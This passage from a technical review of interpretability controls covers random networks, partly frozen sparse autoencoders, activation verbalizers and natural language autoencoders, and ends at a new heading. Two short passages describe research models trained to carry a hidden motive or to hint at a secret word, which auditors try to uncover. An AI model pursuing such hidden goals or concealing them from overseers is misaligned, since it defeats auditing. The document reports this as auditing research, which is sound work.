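Giorlandino and Goldt's 60-layer networks could not learn when started in either failure mode. Designers choose initial weights that allow a model to train, so Pythia's step-0 networks probably keep tokens apart. Nobody chose the resampled networks' weight sizes to allow training, but their high label scores suggest that these networks also keep tokens apart.

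*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights gives any two different prompts different final vectors with probability 1. The squared distance between the two vectors is an analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, and such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. At least one choice of weights separates the prompts, which rules out the first case. The proof requires smooth activation functions and doesn't show how far apart the vectors are.

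The theorem applies to whole prompts, so "file" has a different vector after "nail" than after "open the", even in a random network. A later layer can have a single-token feature only if the token affects the vector more than its context does. This is likely when random attention roughly averages the preceding text. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, while the skip connection carries the current token's vector at full length.

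Researchers had seen similar results in older architectures. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Classifiers identified words more accurately from the activations of untrained LSTMs than from those of any trained LSTM, although the trained ones were better for grammatical tagging. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random sentence encoders did best on tasks that largely depend on noticing certain words.

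### Whether random layers add sparsity

Heap and colleagues began by plotting three features in two dimensions. They drew 10,000 samples from a distribution that produces mostly small values and a few very large ones, so the points formed arms along the feature directions. After the points passed through a random two-layer MLP with a ReLU, the arms were still visible, with fewer points between them. This suggested that random layers might strengthen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

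For a larger test, they generated vectors in 256 dimensions from 512 true features, with about five active at a time and some much more common than others. They passed 10,000 of these vectors through a random MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons, and trained separate autoencoders on its inputs and outputs. As a control, they repeated this with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the synthetic data. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds.

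Standard autoencoders can recover the true features from the MLP's inputs, but nobody knows what the true features of its outputs should be. Heap and colleagues therefore measured sparse structure indirectly. They varied the sparsity penalty from 0.001 to 100 and plotted the variance each autoencoder explained against the sparsity of its feature activations. If autoencoders reach greater sparsity on one dataset than on another at the same explained variance, the first dataset presumably has more sparse structure.

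| Comparison at equal explained variance | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic inputs and Gaussian inputs | The synthetic inputs allow much greater sparsity |
| Outputs of the random MLP for the same two inputs | The synthetic data allow only slightly greater sparsity |
| GloVe word vectors and Gaussian inputs | A smaller gap than for the synthetic inputs |
| GloVe or Gaussian inputs, before and after a random MLP | Both allow greater sparsity afterwards |

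GloVe is an older set of word vectors based on how often words occur near each other. Its 400,000 vectors are a more realistic test than the synthetic data, but Heap and colleagues used only one random seed for this part. They also applied the procedure to Pythia's embedding matrices, though the curves they present are for GloVe. GloVe's smaller gap means that real word vectors have less of this sparse structure than data designed to have it.

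The outputs of a random MLP seem fairly sparse whatever the input, which supports the idea that random layers add sparsity. But the measure also depends on how evenly variance is spread across directions. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction is difficult to compress because no direction matters more than any other. Multiplying that noise by a large, square random matrix puts about 89% of the variance in half of the directions, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while ignoring the other half. The curve would improve even though, by the derivation above, the multiplication adds no sparse features. A Gaussian control with the same covariance as the MLP's outputs would help to separate the two effects.

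The ReLU alone adds only modest sparsity. According to *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024), the values in a random layer approach a Gaussian distribution as the layer widens. A ReLU sets about half of these values to zero, whereas only about 1% of the synthetic features are active at a time. Still, a layer whose individual neurons have roughly Gaussian values can have sparse structure along other directions, as a random embedding table does.

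Random connections can create new sparse features under the right conditions. In a construction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron reads a random subset of yes-or-no variables and detects whether at least two are active. Averaging the neurons that read both variables in a pair shows whether both are active. When few variables are active at once, the number of neurons needed for all pairs among $m$ variables grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, while the number of pairs grows as $m^2$. A network like this could have a feature for "stop" after "don't". However, the construction depends on carefully chosen subsets, and an ordinary random network has no such design. Features from the random Pythia networks also have low token entropy, which gives little sign of combinations like this.

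Added sparsity can't produce good labels by itself. If a random MLP makes Gaussian noise look sparse, the resulting features still have no connection to the text. In the Pythia control that used fresh noise for every token, labels scored at chance. That control kept its trained layers, but random layers couldn't have connected the noise to words either. So any sparsity that random layers add can raise label scores only by sharpening differences that already existed between the input tokens. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both preservation and amplification, and left open which matters more in language models.

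### Untrained layers can still compute

A network with random weights can transform its input in useful ways. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. With 1,024 dimensions, these networks achieved perfect accuracy on four tasks.

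| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Only unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A wide random network performs many computations in different parts of its activation space, and training the embeddings steers the input into a small part where the computation happens to be useful. The network must be wide for this to work. With 16 dimensions, the random network's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size reached 97.2%.

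The approach worked less well when the network had to store many facts. In a test of memorizing arbitrary associations, the network with frozen layers learned 4.5% of them, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. When trained on simple children's stories, a 512-dimensional network with frozen layers wrote mostly grammatical but incoherent text. Its loss was 2.64, about the same as a fully trained network with 32 dimensions.

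These networks differ from the ones in the Pythia experiments because their embeddings were trained to suit the random layers. Heap and colleagues used either random embeddings or embeddings trained for the original layers, and didn't adjust either kind to suit the random layers. The right-hand column of the table is a closer comparison, since both the embeddings and the layers are random and only the readout is trained. Those networks did badly on three of the four tasks. Random layers therefore contain useful computations, but there is little reason to expect a dictionary to reveal them unless the embeddings have been trained to use them. Zhong and Andreas suggested trying automated neuron labelling on their own networks, which would be a good test of this.

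Later theory shows that a carefully chosen input can also steer an untrained transformer. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with random embeddings, attention and output weights can reproduce a kernel estimator, given the right prompt. A kernel estimator predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on those closest to the new case.

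### The autoencoder learns from real text

The Pythia autoencoders were trained on activations from real text. So even when the network was random, the autoencoders had learned something about language, if only which tokens exist and how often they occur.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied a similar situation in neuroscience, asking whether one brain area could recover sparse signals from another if the signals had to pass through a narrow bundle of nerve fibres. As an example, they describe dictionary learning on small patches of natural images that a random matrix had compressed to half as many values. The directions in the learned dictionary looked like noise. But when researchers correlated each feature's activity with the original patches, they found the same edge-like patterns that dictionary learning produces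 from uncompressed images.

Random compression scrambled the feature directions but did not change when each feature was active. Automated labelling relies only on when a feature is active, so a feature for "file" gets the same label whether its direction is learned or random.

Hillar and Sommer also proved conditions that guarantee this recovery. Suppose each data vector has at most $k$ active features and different sparse combinations produce different vectors. Then, given a suitable and large enough sample, any dictionary that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ active features per vector must match the original, apart from the order and scale of the features. If only one feature is active at a time, one example of each feature is enough. The token vectors that enter a language model have only one active feature each, so an ideal learner would need only one example of each vocabulary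 item.

The guarantee becomes impractical when more features are active. For 512 features with five active, the theorem uses a sample of about $4 \times 10^{23}$ vectors, although autoencoders do well with far fewer. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve. The theorem shows that sparse causes can still be recovered after random mixing, but it doesn't prove that a particular autoencoder will find them in a deep network.

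Probing research had already faced the problem that a tool can learn what the network hasn't. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes do surprisingly well on random networks, so accuracy alone doesn't show what a network's activations encode. It proposes measuring description length, which also accounts for the effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy. Trained and random networks were very different by that measure.

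A powerful enough tool can succeed even on an untrained network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained flexible nonlinear maps between a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". For randomly initialized language models, the maps predicted with 100% accuracy how changes to the algorithm's steps should affect the output. Simpler maps were enough for models that had trained for longer.

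An autoencoder is much less flexible than these maps. It has a single hidden layer and is trained without target concepts, so it can't easily supply an algorithm that the network lacks. It may not even learn much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that dictionaries performed competitively when their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

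### The explainer's knowledge of language

The explainer was trained on far more text than the autoencoder, and it can find a theme in almost any few excerpts. For one feature in layer 20 of a resampled Pythia-6.9B, the strongest excerpts all contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer labelled it "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A feature in layer 4 of the same network fired on "Christian", and two of its three strongest excerpts were about Hans Christian Andersen. Its label mentioned strong connotations "often related to religion or technology".

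Labels like these make random features sound more meaningful than they are, but a theme raises the score only if it also fits text that the explainer wasn't given. The explainer also produced labels with themes for the fresh-noise control, but these scored at chance, so invented themes can't account for the high scores of the other random networks. For a feature like "Stark", a vague theme probably lowers the score, as it seems to have done for "circuit" and "blind".

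The labels are much more likely to mislead a reader who doesn't check the scores. One control feature responds only to noise, but its label describes prepositions and articles that bind phrases together, which sounds like a plausible grammatical pattern.

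## Randomizing the dictionary, or withholding the activations

When researchers randomize a network, the autoencoder can still learn from the text and the explainer can still use what it learned about language. To measure what those parts contribute, researchers can keep the trained network and change another part of the process. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues fixed some of the autoencoder's directions at random values and trained the rest as usual. In a related control, a language model meant to describe activations receives only the text that produced them.

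### Three partly random dictionaries

An autoencoder has two directions for each feature. The encoder direction determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions with restrictions on one or the other:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains freely.
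- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values. Training sets only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires.

Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen version on an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. This made them suspect that most of an autoencoder's reconstruction quality comes from small adjustments to random directions.

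They worked with layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Most of the results below are for BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The average was 160.

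### Labels for the frozen dictionaries

For the labelling test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features at random from each dictionary, excluding those that fired on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. A second instance of the model then scored the label by detection on 100 texts: 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not.

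Labels averaged 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. If scores vary between features about as much as they did for Pythia-6.9B, this 0.02 gap between averages of 200 features is hardly more than sampling noise. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also read the texts behind some of the best-scoring features. Their example labels include "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and "terms related to measurements and quantities". These labels are broad, and a test with random negatives does little to penalize them for that.

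The other measures were explained variance, probing and causal editing. The probe receives only the one or five features most relevant to a concept, such as the language of a text. In the editing test, researchers transfer feature activations from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. This table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

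| BatchTopK dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched fully trained autoencoders on every measure, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" them. In the abstract, the causal editing score (0.73, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders) comes from the soft-frozen baseline, while the probing score (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen-decoder baseline. The frozen decoder, whose directions are truly fixed, scored only 0.55 on editing.

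Across all models, layers and baselines, the fully trained dictionaries were also significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three runs per version, so the cases without a significant difference are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

The probing results may partly reflect selection, because the test picks the most relevant features out of tens of thousands. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in such a large set, some features will correlate with any concept by chance. When the probe could use five features instead of one, the fully trained dictionary's lead over the soft-frozen one grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

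The editing score has a different problem, which is that an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often the other attributes stay the same, which would be 1. At layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. The trained dictionaries hardly edit anything in these two settings, so only layer 12 of Gemma gives an informative comparison with random dictionaries.

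### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The name "soft-frozen" suggests that the directions hardly learn. But a unit vector $w$ whose cosine similarity with its starting direction $w_0$ is 0.8 has the form

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u, \qquad \lVert u\rVert = 1,\quad u \perp w_0$$

and training can choose $u$ freely. Suppose the network uses a feature with direction $f$, perpendicular to $w_0$. Training can set $u = f$, which gives $w$ a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1.

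Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance that any soft-frozen direction could match a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the dictionary must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out exact matches, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 is still far higher than random directions would typically have.

In the reconstruction tests, a dictionary with fully frozen decoder directions, drawn in the same way as the soft-frozen ones, explained 43% of the variance. The soft-frozen dictionary explained 79% and the fully trained one 85%. Letting each direction move by up to 37 degrees therefore closed about five-sixths of the gap between the fully frozen and fully trained dictionaries.

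Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, which leaves a free component of length 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while the score for probing with one feature stayed at 0.64. The probing and editing scores are less sensitive to the limit than reconstruction. This part of the study did not include label scores.

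Even the fully frozen decoder sometimes depended on the trained network. For the frozen-decoder results in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the network's real activations, so more of them lay where those activations vary most. This raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

The more important objection is that the soft-frozen version left the encoder free to learn from a trained network's activations. Labels depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so the label score of 0.88 mostly reflects the encoder, which was not randomized. When the encoder directions were random, the label scores dropped. The label score is therefore more sensitive to learning in the dictionary than the comparison of 0.88 with 0.90 suggests.

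Still, three in ten frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7. A likely reason is that a trained network gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so the tokens furthest along a random direction often have something in common.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a fully random dictionary on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They compared published autoencoders for four of its layers with untrained ones by looking at the images that activated each feature. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained features were ambiguous too, and the difference was not always sharp.

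### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma or Llama, so Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and formed each data vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. Then they trained dictionaries of 3,200 features with a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

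When all the true features were equally common, three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. These were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature in the dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its hard limit on the number of active features for every data vector, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

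In a more realistic version, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

These percentages count rare and common features equally, and the dictionaries recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. The probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for approximately

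$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activations. For $q$ between 0.07 and 0.09, this is 50 to 59%. For TopK's 43% it is about 99%. The three weaker types therefore found features responsible for roughly half of what happens in the data. That is still a poor result for dictionaries with ideal settings, but it is much less extreme than 7 to 9% sounds, and it helps to explain how they could reconstruct so much.

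The synthetic features were also independent, which Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that correlations would only make the task harder. On SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types. All of them still explained at least 77% of the variance.

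The synthetic data might also be more crowded than real activations. It has 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma dictionaries use 160 features in 2,304 dimensions. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK dictionaries were about as competitive as frozen versions of the other types. The synthetic experiment is therefore good evidence that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery of the true features, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many features a real dictionary misses.

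### Measures that reward a learned dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder and looking at the gap on each measure separately. Two later studies found measures on which the gap is large.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used dictionary features to find corresponding terms in different collections, such as biomedical vocabularies, giving more weight to rare features. As a control, the study replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and sparsity. It scored the matches by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct match in first place, ½ for second place, and so on. On three biomedical tests, the trained dictionary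 led by 0.10 to 0.13. The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every test, even with the extra weight on rare features, so sparse codes and a large dictionary are not enough for this task.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how much a dictionary learns by changing the amount of training data. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Label scores did not consistently improve over the same range, and dictionaries trained on less data sometimes scored higher than the reference.

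This supports Korznikov and colleagues' main point and avoids the difficulty of deciding how frozen a dictionary is. Average label scores can stay the same while most of the features change. But agreement with a larger training run measures reproducibility, and two dictionaries could agree on features the network doesn't use.

### Withholding the activations

Other tools don't use a dictionary. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input in place of words, and describes them or answers questions about them. But it might answer from the text or from its own knowledge instead of from the activations.

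Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by withholding the activations. They define privileged information as information accessible from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They compared two verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the input text and the question. The tests, taken from earlier work on verbalizers, asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One verbalizer, LIT, was trained to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts one token's activation into a copy of the model that has had no such training.

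| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Patchscopes did worst even though it got one attempt for every layer of the model and was marked correct if any attempt contained the answer. LIT beat the text-only model on some kinds of fact, such as, with Llama, an athlete's sport, but did worse on others.

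The comparison shows that a model can pass these tests by reading the text, but a verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues checked whether it could recover the text from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct passages from the activations of layer 15, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore get its whole score by reconstructing the text and answering from general knowledge.

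To make a test that a verbalizer could not pass using general knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. In the strictest version, the attributes were imaginary too. The target model learned the facts, but both verbalizers scored zero on every question. In another version, Li and colleagues shuffled real attributes between people, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

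They then trained the verbalizer on the imaginary people too, and its average accuracy rose to 0.24 for LIT. LIT did no worse, averaging 0.27, when the activations came from a target model that had never been trained on these people. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would account for part of both figures. The rest seems to come from what the verbalizer learned in its own training. This target model serves as a control, as an untrained network does for feature labels.

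Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and mainly question-answering tasks, so larger models or other training methods could do better. But the problem extends beyond their two verbalizers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that their own question-answering verbalizers are hard to evaluate because the verbalizers might be recovering the text.

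### Natural language autoencoders

A newer type of verbalizer learns without questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into the activation. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

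This reward does not prevent the verbalizer from copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw it quote sentences from the context. It can't copy everything, because its texts have fewer than 500 tokens and many contexts are longer. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests of what the texts convey, so they use those tests only to compare natural language autoencoders with each other.

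The researchers rely on other evidence to show that the texts describe the model. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led them to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another experiment, they edited a text so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then chose odd numbers more often.

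Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. They accept that the editing experiment shows a causal connection to the model's choice. But the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might be responding to that content as a new instruction, whether or not the original text described a belief correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input was substantial but roughly constant during training, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details became more common.

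The doubt that Li and colleagues raised also applies to one of the most impressive results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a model with a hidden motive, acquired partly from invented documents about a study of reward-model biases. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. But the autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its weights contained implicit knowledge of those documents. The activation could have merely prompted the verbalizer to recall the study from memory. That would be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the information.

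Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided both problems. They used versions of four open models, each version trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers came from the original models and had no further training, so they couldn't have learned from training which word was secret. The prompts contained none of the three words and were the same for all versions of a model. At positions in these prompts, the verbalizers' texts named the correct word 12 to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time.

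The text and the verbalizer stayed the same between versions, so the difference must come from the activations. This is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information, but it covers an easy case, because the models had been trained to retain one common word throughout the conversation.

Even when the text contains the answer, a verbalizer may help a weak model find it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with verbalizer texts for a few activations than with the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the document alone. The result of a text-only control therefore depends on which model reads the text.

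Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the texts reveal if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Answering this requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint, which the text doesn't state. Performance stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite earlier work in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than a reader with only the transcript.

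### What each control isolates

Each control removes a different possible source of a high score.

| Control | What is random or missing | What an equally high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Everything the network learned | The score doesn't require a network that has learned anything |
| Frozen decoder | Learned directions for reconstruction | The score doesn't require the dictionary to find the network's own directions |
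| Frozen encoder | Learned directions that determine when features fire | The score doesn't require the dictionary to learn which inputs belong together |
| Text without activations | All information about the network's internal state | The text and general knowledge are enough to pass the test |
| Same text, different target model | Any difference in the text | The answer doesn't depend on the target model |

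Randomizing the network tests whether a labelled feature reflects training, while freezing the dictionary tests the narrower claim that the autoencoder found the units the network uses. A frozen dictionary could score perfectly on a network that has learned many concepts, because its activations still come from that network. This probably explains why the frozen dictionaries yielded features for kindness and future deadlines, whereas Heap and colleagues found mostly features for particular tokens in random networks.

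Withholding the activations matters most when the correct answer is a fact about the text or the world. In detection and fuzzing, the judge predicts when a feature fires, which it can't work out from the passages without a useful label, even for a single-token feature in a random network. The text-only control therefore wouldn't detect the problem found with random networks. Testing on a random network, in turn, wouldn't show whether a verbalizer was answering from memory.

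## Single neurons, and networks for images, board games and proteins

Most of the high scores for random networks so far come from sparse autoencoders trained on activations from text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists saliency maps, probes and even causal analyses among the other methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

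However, some tests distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the clearest examples, from board games and proteins, researchers compared units with a fixed list of concepts instead of asking a language model to label them.

### Neurons without a dictionary

Nobody has to train anything to find a neuron. If labels for untrained neurons scored well, the autoencoder couldn't be the reason.

There is little evidence on this for language models. Bills and colleagues experimented with the training time of the model whose neurons they labelled, but most published scores are for fully trained models. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their trained transformer and the features of its shuffled copy, but not the shuffled copy's neurons.

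A rough calculation suggests that untrained neurons would score badly. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 equally common tokens with random embeddings, and a neuron computes a random weighted sum of the current token's embedding, followed by a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the neuron's values follow a bell curve across the vocabulary, so it fires on about half of all tokens. The highest value is about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, the tenth highest about 3.5 and the hundredth about 2.9. Activation therefore declines gradually down the ranking, and no short list of words accounts for it.

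Even a label that correctly named the ten strongest tokens would predict little. If the listed tokens make up a fraction $p$ of the text and have a mean activation of $m$, the correlation between the label and the activations is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{p}\;\frac{m-0.40}{0.58}$$

where 0.40 and 0.58 are the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve after a ReLU. With $p$ = 10/50,000 and $m$ = 3.8, $r$ is about 0.08. A test that oversamples top activations would give a higher score, and real words are far from equally common, so this number is only a guide.

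An autoencoder trained on the same activations can do much better, because it can learn a direction close to the embedding of "file", along which almost every other token has a value near zero, and set a threshold that removes the rest. If this is right, the single-token units in random networks come from the autoencoder's search for sparse directions. Labelling the neurons of Pythia's step-0 checkpoints would test this explanation.

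### Matching image units to regions

Researchers could label neurons in image networks automatically before language models could write the labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a set of images covering 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

To label a unit, they run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each location. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of locations, scale the activation map up to the size of the image, and mark the region $M$ where it is above the threshold. Then they compare this region with the region $L_c$ that contains concept $c$, adding up the overlaps across images:

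$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit counts as a detector if its best concept has an IoU above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

Chance would rarely reach the threshold of 0.04, even though it sounds low. A region that covers 0.5% of the pixels at random has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 with any concept. The small region also means that the method can't find a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, because even a unit that fires only inside it has an IoU below 0.04.

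The networks Bau and colleagues tested included an AlexNet (an early image classifier) with random weights. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also tracks units through training. In an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, when the network had processed 2.56 million images. One unit responded to snowy mountains as early as step 2,446. Two others first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes.

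The detectors also depended on the training task. A network trained to colourize grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Many of the networks shared one architecture, and all were tested on the same images, so a method that described only the images or the architecture would not produce these differences.

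The closest equivalent of a single-token feature in an image network is probably a colour or texture detector. In the first layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, 36 of 57 interpretable units detected colours and 2 detected objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of 194 detected colours and 114 detected objects. A random network could therefore have a fairly large number of interpretable units that are just simple detectors. A breakdown by category would reveal this, as token entropy does for text.

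### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying $Q^\top$. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated and unrotated activations, accuracy was 51.7% and 51.9%, respectively. The network had therefore learned to align concepts with its neurons, though it could classify images about as well without doing so.

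This control would not work on a sparse autoencoder. If every activation vector $x$ becomes $Qx$, an autoencoder can replace $W_d$ with $QW_d$, $W_e$ with $W_eQ^\top$ and $b_d$ with $Qb_d$. Its features then fire exactly as before, and its loss is the same because

$$\lVert Qx - Q\hat{x}\rVert = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert$$

The labels would not change either. Because a dictionary can be used to find concepts anywhere in a layer, finding them doesn't show that training aligned them with neurons.

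### Chess and Othello

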